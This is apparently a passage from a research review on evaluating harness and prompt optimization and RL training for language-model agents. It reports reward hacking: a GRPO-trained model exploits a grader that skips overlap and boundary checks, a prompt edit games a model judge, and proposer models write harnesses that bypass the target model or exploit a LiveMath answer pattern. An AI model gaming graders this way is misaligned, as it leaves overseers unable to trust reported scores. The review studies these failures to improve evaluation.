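Once a model has trained on a task, its score on that task no longer shows how well it would do on a new one, because it may have memorized the answer. Comparing that score with the scores of commercial models that weren't trained on the task is also unfair. Training therefore needs the same three-way split as harness optimization, with training tasks in place of the search set.

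All attempts at a task belong in the same part of this split. *HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) followed this rule when turning agents' runs into training data, because two attempts at one bug can be nearly identical.

Held-out tasks don't protect against a faulty grader. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that new tasks scored by the old grader can reveal memorization but not a shortcut that works on every task. To catch the shortcut, the team needs an independent check, such as expert review or tests written by someone else. Wahi also describes canaries, tasks with a deliberately wrong reference answer. A model that solves such a task correctly should be marked wrong, so a pass suggests that the model has seen the answer key or that the grader is broken.

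### A model that exploited its grader

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a shortcut in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to pack circles into a square without overlaps while making the sum of their radii as large as possible. They deliberately trained it with a grader that didn't check whether the circles overlapped or stayed inside the square. A correct grader ran only between phases of training.

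The model soon reached 35.46 on the faulty grader, but the correct grader scored the same solution 0. After a repair added the two missing checks, the two graders agreed again, at 2.607. The model then exploited a smaller fault in the repaired grader, which still allowed overlaps of up to $10^{-8}$ when the limit was $10^{-12}$. After another repair, the model reached a valid score of 2.636, which matches the result of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms.

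Some exploits are harder to spot than a score 13 times higher than the best valid one. In another of Luo and colleagues' experiments, the model had to place 11 points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. It put points outside the triangle and scored 0.027. That score looked plausible, since a valid solution later scored 0.036, and only the correct grader revealed the problem. Because Luo and colleagues planted the faults, their experiments show how training exploits a weak grader but not how common such graders are.

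Prompt optimization can exploit a grader too. Wahi describes a production system where one prompt edit raised a model judge's approval rate for the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit made the agent copy the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make it more precise at identifying defects.

### Prompt optimization against reinforcement learning

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information about a run that may be thousands of words long. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a language model can learn more from each run by reading its trace and the grader's messages, such as a compiler error. Their optimizer, GEPA, changes only the prompts:

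1. Choose a prompt from a pool. The pool starts with one simple prompt, and later choices favor prompts that score best on many validation tasks.
2. Run the system on a few training tasks with this prompt.
3. Show a language model the traces, scores and written feedback, and ask it for a better prompt.
4. Rerun the same tasks. If the score improves, add the new prompt to the pool and test it on the validation tasks.
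5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Step 1 keeps a prompt as a candidate if it does best on even one task, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. On four tasks, GEPA gained 12.4 points on average, while a version that always edited the best prompt so far gained 6.1.

On HotpotQA, the system searches for documents twice, and the second search started with a one-line prompt asking for a query. GEPA expanded that prompt into detailed advice on finding what the first search missed. For example, if the first document covers a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

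Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task:

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting help from another model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
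| AIME-2025 (competition math) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for GRPO. The paper's headline claim that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts but kept searching until it had used 3,593. GEPA's full searches used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

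The results don't show that prompts are generally better than training. Almost all of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA. GRPO did better on the two math sets together, although AIME has only 30 problems, so the 6-point gap on it could be luck. The RL runs were also short. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, and GRPO's one-point gain on HotpotQA suggests that the model had barely started to learn the task. GEPA also received written feedback while GRPO received only a number, so some of the lead may come from the extra information.

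### Later tests of GEPA

Agrawal is also one of the lead authors of *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), which is less favorable to prompt optimization. It concludes that changing the prompt alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. Tiwari and colleagues trained for up to 1,500 steps, and tested RL alone against a combination of RL and GEPA. They fitted a curve to each run's validation accuracy to estimate the level at which it would stop improving:

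| Task | RL alone | RL and GEPA together |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| Competition math | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| HoVer-hard (a harder version of HoVer) | 17.3 | 25.0 |

They also tested the combined method's new weights and new prompts separately. On HoVer-hard, the new weights alone scored 11.6%, the new prompts alone 10.6%, and both together 21.2%. In math, the new weights accounted for almost all of the improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%. This fits the earlier experiments, where GEPA was strongest on document-search tasks. It is easier to write instructions for what to search for next than for how to be better at math.

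Other papers also find that the result depends on the task. *p1* (2026), a paper on optimizing prompts with fewer training questions, found that GEPA barely changed scores on mixed reasoning tasks. Wahi cites *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026), in which a simpler prompt search was competitive and GRPO did better on some tasks.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompt optimized with GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The gain is statistically significant, but the prompt includes an instruction to output only the final answer in a box. Since the grader checks for an exact match, some of the gain may come from cleaner formatting rather than better math.

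### Changing the weights and the harness together

Tiwari and colleagues' combined method alternates between the two kinds of learning. GEPA updates a set of four or eight prompts before each block of six training steps. The RL algorithm then divides the attempts at each task among these prompts and compares all the attempts as one group, using the same advantage formula as GRPO.

This helps with tasks that the model almost never solves. If every attempt fails under one prompt, some may succeed under another, which gives the group a training signal. On an artificial task of finding a path through a graph, the original model scored close to zero. RL alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps, while the combined method started to improve around step 50.

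In *HarnessX* (2026), the Darwin Agent Team applied a similar idea to the whole harness. Claude Opus 4.6 read the traces and edited the harness, while the team used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on the same rollouts, without collecting extra ones. GRPO compared attempts at the same task even if they came from different versions of the harness. Training the model as well as changing the harness raised the highest score on GAIA from 37.4% with harness changes alone to 41.7%, and on WebShop, a simulated online store, from 49% to 54%.

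Each gain is four or five tasks out of about 100, measured on the same tasks used for the optimization. The comparison also has no run that trains the model with a fixed harness, so it can't show whether changing both works better than training alone.

Luo and colleagues' system, HASE, lets the model edit its own harness. In each rollout, the model can rewrite files such as its prompt or memory code, but must then submit a solution, and the reward depends on that solution. Edits carry over to later rollouts only if they pass a separate review. On the 11-point problem, the best valid score was 0.036 when both the harness and the weights could change, and 0.022 when the weights stayed fixed. The grader was repaired in both runs, so changing the weights probably accounts for much of the difference, although one run of each kind is weak evidence.

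Fan and Huang's HELIX prepares for this kind of training, but they haven't trained a model with it yet. They built 64 variants of a coding harness and ran each one on 100 tasks. The best variant solved 52 tasks and the original solved 50. Even if all 64 variants were equally good, the best could easily lead by that much through luck.

Their data is more informative about what a training set needs. In a separate test on SWE-bench, 411 runs passed the official grader, but only 205 left the test files alone and contained no stray links or file paths. Training on every passing run would also teach the model to make messy changes. Fan and Huang turned 200 runs from this test into 438 training records, including clean solutions to imitate and pairs of a better and a worse solution to the same task.

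### Replacing a large model with a small trained one

If a small model can learn a company's tasks well enough, the company may no longer need a larger one for them. HASE provides two comparisons of this kind, both on existing datasets. In one, the model has to identify a disease from a patient's description. With five examples in its prompt, Qwen3-8B was right 59.4% of the time. With the harness from HASE, it reached 87.0% on 212 test cases, about the same as the 86.8% that Meta-Harness reached with GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times the size. Luo and colleagues treat this mainly as a test of the harness, so it provides little evidence of how much the training contributed.

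In the other comparison, the models wrote formulas for predicting the returns of large Chinese stocks. In simulated trading from 2021 to 2024, the formulas from HASE beat the market by 14.4% a year, against 7.9% for those from GPT-OSS-120B. But the two sets of formulas were about equally accurate, with rank correlations of 0.030 and 0.032 between predicted and actual returns, so much of the difference in profit may be due to luck. Luo and colleagues report no costs for either comparison, so they don't show whether a company would save money after paying for the training.

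A specialized model may also be hard to retrain when the company's work changes. Tiwari and colleagues took a model that had learned math through RL and trained it on HoVer-hard. Its accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model that had learned math through the combined method did nearly as well on HoVer-hard as one with no earlier training. A company that uses RL alone can avoid the problem by retraining from the original model.

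## Whether the gains hold on tasks the search has not seen

Many published gains were measured on the same tasks that guided the search. A score on those tasks can rise because the harness improved, but also because the search kept a lucky result, wrote answers into the harness, or allowed more attempts. Several studies from 2026 try to separate these causes.

### The luck of the winner

Suppose a search produces 40 harnesses that are all exactly as good as the original, tests each one once, and returns the highest scorer. Suppose also that random noise gives each score a standard deviation of 4 points, close to the run-to-run noise of 3.7 points for one pass over 89 tasks in the earlier example. The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks, on average, about 8.6 points better than it is.

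For $K$ equally good candidates with noise $\sigma$, the expected overstatement is $\sigma \kappa_K$, where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Candidates | $\kappa_K$ | Overstatement with 4 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to the noise. Running every harness four times would halve the noise, which would halve the bias to 4.3 points.

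Real candidates aren't equally good, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give that part as

$$h = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and $e$ is the noise that differs from one candidate to the next. (Noise that all candidates share, such as an unusually easy set of tasks, doesn't affect which one wins.) If $s$ is 2 points and $e$ is 4, then $h$ is 0.2. The best of 40 would lead the average candidate by about 9.7 points, of which only 1.9 would be real.

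Even with only two candidates per round, a search can accept harnesses on inflated scores. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) lists three harnesses that its search accepted with scores of 31.6%, 32.7% and 32.3%. On a fresh test, they scored 28.2%, 28.8% and 30.5%. A lucky score also distorts later comparisons, because new candidates have to beat it. In another of the paper's searches, one unusually high score led the search to reject eight candidates in a row. The remedy is to retest each accepted harness before judging the next candidate.

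### What happens when a search reuses its validation set

Developers usually choose among many candidates by their validation scores, so the calculation for 40 candidates applies to those scores too. Reusing the validation tasks over many rounds inflates the scores further, because a harness that happens to suit those tasks becomes the starting point for the next round and keeps its inflated score.

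Hu and Tang measured the effect with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed selection set, and kept the best if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out items. After 20 rounds with 16 selection items, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points above the held-out score, depending on the task and the model. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, a set of questions from bank customers, the average selection score in the 16-item searches rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

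They also tested the prompt optimizer GEPA. These are its gains in points when it had 16 validation items:

| Task | Gain on the validation items | Gain on the held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation items, GEPA's validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points, but its held-out gains were no larger than with the small validation set. For the same number of test runs, GEPA could try about ten times as many revisions with the small set, which apparently made up for the noisier choices between them. So a team on a tight budget can search with a small validation set, provided it doesn't report the score from that set.

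Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't improve the final held-out results in these experiments. However, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still too large to confirm a gain of 3 points. Hu and Tang studied only written instructions, not agent tasks. Agents would probably show more bias because their runs are noisier.

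A developer can estimate in advance how large a gain luck could produce. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) did this by simulation in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. They took the difference between the old and new prompts' scores on each validation task, shifted these differences to average zero, and flipped their signs at random. They did this once for each candidate, kept the best result, and repeated the procedure 20,000 times.

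SkillOpt and GEPA each raised validation scores by 6 points in an experiment on math problems, but only GEPA's gain held up on new problems. SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a file of written advice, made 20 comparisons on 50 problems. Luck alone would produce a median gain of 6.2 points under those conditions, and SkillOpt's gain on held-out problems was 0.4 points. GEPA compared three candidates on 100 problems, where luck alone would produce a gain above 4.9 points only 5% of the time.

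The simulation can't replace a held-out set, though. With another model, SkillOpt raised its selection score on HotpotQA from 62.0 to 77.6, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points.

### Harness search against repeated attempts

A search that tests five harnesses on the same tasks makes five attempts at each task. Someone could also make five attempts with the original harness and keep any that passed. Wang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared four ways of spending the same number of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1:

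- **Parallel sampling** makes five separate attempts with the original harness and picks one.
- **Sequential refinement** also keeps the original harness, but gives each new attempt a summary of the previous one.
- **Harness evolution** revises a single harness for all the tasks after each pass through them.
- **Harness scaling** gives each task its own harness and revises it after each attempt at that task.

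The harness evolution experiments used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), an optimizer that edits prompts, tools, memory and control code. AHE normally also searches outside sources for harnesses tuned to the benchmark, so that search was turned off. The original harness gives the model only a command line. Each model did all the work itself, including revising its own harness.

These are the average percentages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the second column, the methods had no access to the tests. In the other two, they could use the tests for feedback and to choose among results:

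| Method | No tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

With tests available, parallel sampling scored 82.0% and harness evolution scored 69.7%. Without tests, parallel sampling still gained about 4 points by having the model judge its own attempts, while harness evolution did slightly worse than no search. GPT-5.4's score fell the most, from 75.3% to 69.7%.

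The 12-point gap overstates the advantage of repeated attempts. For parallel sampling, "pass@1" is the score after using the tests to pick the best of five attempts, so it is equivalent to the original harness's pass@5. The 69.7% for harness evolution comes from a single attempt with the finished harness. If a task also counts as solved for harness evolution when any of five attempts passes, its score rises to 79.0%, 3 points behind parallel sampling.

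Wang and colleagues reply, in effect, that a better harness should raise the score of a single attempt, and this one raised it by only 2.1 points. That is a fair argument. When the budget for Opus 4.6 doubled from five attempts to ten, harness evolution rose only from 73.0% to 73.6%, while parallel sampling rose from 84.8% to 88.7%.

Which comparison matters depends on what the developer needs. A developer with 89 problems to solve and tests for all of them should make more attempts. A company whose agent will face new requests usually has no tests for them, so it can't pick out the successful attempt. It needs a harness that does better on its first attempt at tasks that weren't used in the search.

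### Tests on new tasks

Wang and colleagues then split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 search tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 held-out tasks. They ran harness evolution on the first group, chose a harness on the second, and scored it on the third:

| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 |

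The average gain was zero, but 34 tasks are too few to measure it precisely. If about a quarter of results change between identical runs, as in Cline's tests, then with two runs of each harness the standard error of the gain is about 6 points for one model and 3.5 for the average of three. An average gain of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The validation set had only ten tasks, each worth 10 points, so the choice of harness was close to random unless one candidate was far ahead.

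Wang and colleagues conclude that the method overfits severely, but their results suggest that the search produced little gain to lose on new tasks. In the experiment on all 89 tasks, it improved single attempts by only 2.1 points on the same tasks it was using. Most of the edits they describe are sensible and general, such as warning the agent when it is running out of turns and stopping it from finishing before it has produced the required files. A core group of hard tasks stayed unsolved regardless of the harness. The clearest examples of memorized fixes, such as the exact version of a program to install, come from harness scaling, which is meant to fit a single task.

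Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, ran a larger test on SWE-rebench, a collection of recent issues from GitHub. They used 110 search tasks, 50 validation tasks and 108 held-out tasks, reimplemented four published optimizers, and gave each one six rounds with the same models. The original harness solved 34.0% of the held-out tasks. These are the scores for the harness that each optimizer selected:

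| Optimizer | As published | With VERSE |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| AHE | 34.0 | 35.2 |
| HarnessX | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| Self-Harness | 29.6 | 34.9 |

Only Meta-Harness clearly improved on the original harness. In the HarnessX run, the original scored higher on the validation set than every new harness, so the 1.2-point drop is the difference between two tests of the same harness.

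Progress was slow because the edits broke nearly as many tasks as they fixed. In the logs of 18 searches, edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes in outcome that recurred when the task was rerun. Half of the changes did not recur. Before each test, the proposer also named the failing search tasks it expected its edit to fix, and only one in ten of those passed.

VERSE tries to address this by letting the proposer run a draft edit before submitting it. A task counts as fixed only if it passes twice. The proposer can also rewrite its own tools and instructions between rounds. VERSE raised the held-out score of all four optimizers, but three still finished within 2 points of the original harness. Each score comes from a single search, and the searches with VERSE used extra agent runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

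### Adapting the harness to one game

Wang and colleagues found a large benefit in long games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzles on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. On each level, the score is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{\text{actions a human needs}}{\text{actions the agent needs}}\right)^2\right)$$

so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a human gets 0.25. Later levels count for more in the total for each game.

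The starting point was VISTA, a harness designed for these games, with its memory switched off. With Claude Opus 4.8, it averaged 43.3 over the 25 public games. The average rose to 59.3 when the agent could write notes for itself, and to 77.5 when it could also write its own tools and instructions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the corresponding scores were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2. The gain for Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be luck, since the version that could change the whole harness beat the starting version on 19 games and did worse on four.

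In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols, but it misread their size and couldn't compare them reliably visually. With only notes, it used 1,415 actions trying combinations and cleared one of six levels. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

The agent changes its harness while playing the game that determines its score, then starts again from VISTA in the next game, so the experiment does not test whether a tool written for one game helps in another. The comparison also matches the number of game actions but not the amount of computation, since an agent can write and run tools without using up any actions.

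This kind of adaptation can still help when an agent works on one long task with frequent feedback. Over 12 hours of play on five computer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, it raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. But VISTA already gets perfect scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5, so the same experiment with that model would have no room to show a gain.

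### Splitting a gain into three parts

Held-out tasks can show that a gain has disappeared, but not where it came from. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain on the search set into three parts. Let $H_0$ be the original harness, $\hat H$ the evolved one, and $S$ the score. They build two more harnesses for comparison:

- $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the original harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses. If the evolved harness calls the model ten times as often, the original might make ten attempts and take a majority vote.
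- $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$ is the evolved harness without any shortcuts that an audit found, such as a stored answer or a rule that works only because of how the benchmark's creators built it.

The gain from extra computation (test-time scaling) is

$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)$$

The gain from overfitting is what the evolved harness loses when the shortcuts are gone:

$$O = S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})$$

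The remainder is the lead that the cleaned-up harness still has over the original with extra computation:

$$G = S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$$

The three parts add up to the total gain, $S(\hat H) - S(H_0)$. An AI agent does the analysis, and a person checks how it matched the computation and which shortcuts it removed. The audit can miss shortcuts, so $O$ is a lower bound, and $G$ is an upper bound on the general improvement.

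Meta-Harness improved a harness for a small Qwen model, helping it solve 13 more of 48 tasks on SWE-bench Verified. The new harness warned the agent whenever its code change was longer than a few lines, because successful fixes in the search set tended to be short. Without that warning, it solved three fewer tasks. The new harness also called the model 1.44 times as often, and the original harness solved three more tasks when given a comparable amount of computation. The remaining seven came from changes that should be useful in almost any repository, such as telling the agent when an edit command had failed to modify any file.

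Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and optimizer. The gain on the search set was statistically significant in 21 of them. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of those gains and extra computation for 14%, which leaves 32% unexplained. The two causes together accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 cases.

### Shortcuts written into the harness

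The most extreme case is from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness was supposed to improve a harness for a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote a 503-line program that never calls the Qwen model. The program identifies the type of chore by matching words in the request, looks up where each of 47 objects is usually found, and follows a fixed recipe. It completed every game in the search set.

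It also completed 93.3% of the held-out games, including types of chores missing from the search set, so this harness would have passed a held-out test. Ding and colleagues think the proposer had learned about ALFWorld in training. For example, the program has a recipe for cooling objects, although none of the search games required it. But that recipe is to use the fridge, so the proposer could have written it without any training on ALFWorld.

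LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions about advanced mathematics, had a different weakness. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option was right all 21 times. Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE all found this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that selects the option whenever it appears, SkillOpt made it the default choice in its written advice, and AHE told the model to treat it as a serious candidate.

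The same option appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions and is always the correct answer there too. With the harness from Meta-Harness, the 0.8-billion-parameter model got all 53 right, but only 22 of the other 71. As Wahi warns, held-out tasks can't reveal this kind of shortcut. To detect it, a developer has to read the harness or test it on tasks from another source.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether a validation set prevents overfitting. In 16 searches with Meta-Harness, they compared the harness that scored best on the search set with the one that scored best on the validation set. The harness chosen by validation score did better on held-out tasks in ten searches and worse in six. Choosing this way raised the average held-out result by 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 0.8 on LiveMath. A validation set is therefore worth having, but it doesn't guarantee that gains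 will hold on new tasks.

### How far to trust the shares

The 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Averaging the published shares separately for each benchmark gives a very different picture:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (listing creative connections) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
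| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Nearly all of the overfitting comes from ALFWorld, where a fixed program can play the game, and from LiveMath, where one option reveals the answer. On CREATE, which rewards long lists of varied answers, the optimizers mostly learned to query the model more times. A company with a different mix of tasks would get different shares, so the average is weak evidence about harness optimization in general.

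Deciding what counts as overfitting also requires judgment. Ding and colleagues count the ALFWorld program's table of object locations as overfitting because it exploits how the game works. But the same table might be what a company needs if its agent will always work in the same environment, since the program succeeds 93% of the time with no model costs. The LiveMath shortcut is easier to classify because it has nothing to do with mathematics.

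The large remainder on SWE-bench Verified does not prove a general improvement. For two of the models, it made up the entire gain (four and six tasks out of 48), yet their new harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. None of the three formulas has a separate term for selection luck, so when the audit finds no shortcut, the remainder includes that luck. With 48 tasks and the run-to-run noise from the earlier example, the highest-scoring of ten equally good harnesses would appear about 8 points, or nearly four tasks, better than it is. The significance test doesn't correct for this if it treats the winning harness as if it had been chosen in advance.

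On the benchmarks other than ALFWorld, the held-out gain was less than half the search-set gain in 8 of 15 cases, and negative in 4. Some shrinkage would occur even if every harness were a real improvement, because the harnesses were chosen for their high search-set scores. The four losses are harder to explain this way, although the held-out set for SWE-bench has only 50 tasks, which makes its scores less precise.

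### Why HarnessOpt-Bench found gains

Ursekar and colleagues found that most proposers improved the starting harness on the held-out tasks of HarnessOpt-Bench, including those from Terminal-Bench, where Wang and colleagues found no average gain. Both studies kept the final tasks out of the search, so leaked tasks don't explain the difference. Ursekar and colleagues also used fewer Terminal-Bench tasks in the search (17, compared with 45), so a larger search set doesn't explain it either.

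The starting scores were very different. The harness that Ursekar and colleagues supplied solved 24.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 63.2% for the original harness in the other study. A formula from Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, shows why this matters. If the original harness solves a share $p_0$ of tasks, and the new one fixes a share $r$ of the failures and breaks a share $q$ of the successes, the gain is

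$$\Delta = (1 - p_0)\,r - p_0\,q$$

An edit that fixes 10% of the failures and breaks 10% of the successes would raise a 24.1% success rate by 5.2 points, because there are many more failures to fix than successes to break. The same edit would lower a 63.2% success rate by 2.6 points.

A better harness could not solve all of the remaining tasks, however. Giummarra and colleagues define headroom as the gap between the current score and the best score achievable by changing only the model's text input. Nobody can observe that best score directly. The same idea applies to the rest of the harness. In HarnessOpt-Bench, at least 36 points were available, because the existing harness OpenCode solved 60.7% of the same tasks with the same model. A proposer could therefore gain a lot by rediscovering standard features. In the other study, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been unable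 to solve many of the remaining tasks with any harness. They also suspect that the command line alone is enough for most of the tasks their models can solve.

The proposers also differed. HarnessOpt-Bench used newer models, separate from the one running the agent, and Claude Opus 5 did best. Wang and colleagues had older models revise their own harnesses, and GPT-5.4 mini may have been a poor proposer. HarnessOpt-Bench also had the advantage of a larger validation set, with 36 tasks to their ten.

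The starting score is probably the most important of these differences, but it can't explain everything. In the SWE-rebench experiment, the original harness solved only 34.0% of the tasks, which left plenty of failures to fix, yet three of the four published optimizers gained nothing. Separating the causes would require testing Claude Opus 5 as the proposer with both a weak and a strong starting harness, using the same model and tasks, then repeating the test with a weaker proposer.

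## What carries over to other benchmarks and other models

A harness can do well on held-out tasks and still fail outside the benchmark, because the held-out tasks have the same format and grader as the tasks used to tune it. Several studies have tested whether gains carry over by freezing a tuned harness and running it on a different benchmark. Only a few have tested a frozen harness with a different model, and hardly any published work measures the effect on real users.

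### Solving more tasks, or the same tasks more often

Kim and colleagues asked what kind of gain in pass@1 harness optimization produces. The gain can come from expansion, where the agent solves tasks it never solved before, or from elicitation, where it succeeds more often on tasks it already solved some of the time. Pass@k with a large k helps to tell them apart because it counts even rare successes. The distinction matters for transfer because a harness that mainly corrects one model's lapses does little for a model without them.

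They optimized harnesses with Meta-Harness, using Claude Opus 5 as the proposer. They then compared the results with a simple alternative, which is to keep the original harness and use a stronger model. For text classification, the two models were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks were to diagnose a disease from its symptoms (Symptom2Disease), name the criminal charges in a case (LawBench) and identify the starting materials of a chemical reaction (USPTO). Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@64:

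| Dataset | 20B, original harness | 20B, optimized harness | 120B, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 82.1 / 95.8 | 84.7 / 94.8 | 85.1 / 95.8 |
| LawBench | 18.9 / 53.0 | 44.0 / 56.0 | 28.0 / 60.0 |
| USPTO | 6.3 / 28.0 | 9.6 / 32.0 | 16.9 / 35.0 |

On LawBench, the optimized harness put the 20B model 16.05 points ahead of the 120B model on a single attempt. By 11 attempts the lead had reversed, and at 64 the smaller model trailed by 4 points. Most of the smaller model's gain came from elicitation, meaning that it more reliably solved cases it could already solve some of the time. With the original harness, it solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. With the optimized harness, it solved 49 of those and seven others, and the 49 shared cases account for 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1.

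The deficits at pass@64 are only two to four test cases per dataset, so any one of them could be luck. But when Kim and colleagues ran the whole search three times, the optimized 20B model finished below the 120B model at pass@64 each time. Pass@64 also somewhat favors the original harness, which draws new examples for every attempt, because varied attempts are more likely to include one success. When the optimized harness reused one set of prepared notes instead of rebuilding them, its pass@64 fell by two or three points on every dataset.

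For tasks with several steps, they compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA, and GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high reasoning effort on AppWorld. Over all tasks, the two optimized harnesses for each benchmark came close to the stronger alternative or beat it. On the hard tasks, neither beat it at any number of attempts. These are the shares of hard tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts:

| Benchmark | Original harness | Optimized harnesses | Stronger model or effort |
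|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7 | 70.7 to 73.2 | 78.0 |
| AppWorld | 82.5 | 88.9 to 92.1 | 92.1 |

The HotpotQA percentages imply only 41 hard questions, so the deficit is two or three questions. But all 40 harnesses from one search stayed below the 32B model on hard questions. A new search with more hard questions raised pass@1 on them from 56.9% to 59.3%, but did not increase the number the agent solved in 128 attempts.

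The limit on hard tasks is common in these experiments but not universal. Harness changes can sometimes let an agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before, especially if they help it find information. One HotpotQA question is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness used its second search to repeat the question, and in 128 attempts it never found the article on the producer, George Litto. The optimized harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. With an optimized harness, GPT-OSS-20B solved more HotpotQA questions at least once than the 120B model did with the original harness (89.0% against 85.3%).

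### A rule that misfired on Banking77

Kim and colleagues also tested the text-classification harness on three new datasets without further optimization, giving both it and the original harness labeled examples from each. At pass@64, it scored lower than the original by 6 points on FiNER (financial terms), 8 on GoEmotions (emotions in online comments) and 11.3 on Banking77. It was slightly better on the first two at pass@1, but already worse at pass@2. By contrast, Lee and colleagues had found a modest average gain on nine new classification datasets.

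The Banking77 result has a specific cause. The optimized harness looks at the labels in its examples and chooses among three prompts:

1. If the labels have an average length above 40, it uses a prompt written for long labels.
2. If there are at least 30 labels and they are shorter than that, it uses a prompt that lists them all and allows several answers, separated by semicolons.
3. Otherwise, it uses a plain classification prompt.

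The second prompt suits LawBench, which has many short labels and cases with more than one charge. Banking77 also has many short labels, but each question has exactly one correct label. For example, when a customer wrote, "I need a new card and I live in the United States," the model answered with both `order_physical_card` and `country_support`. The grader rejected the response because only `country_support` was correct.

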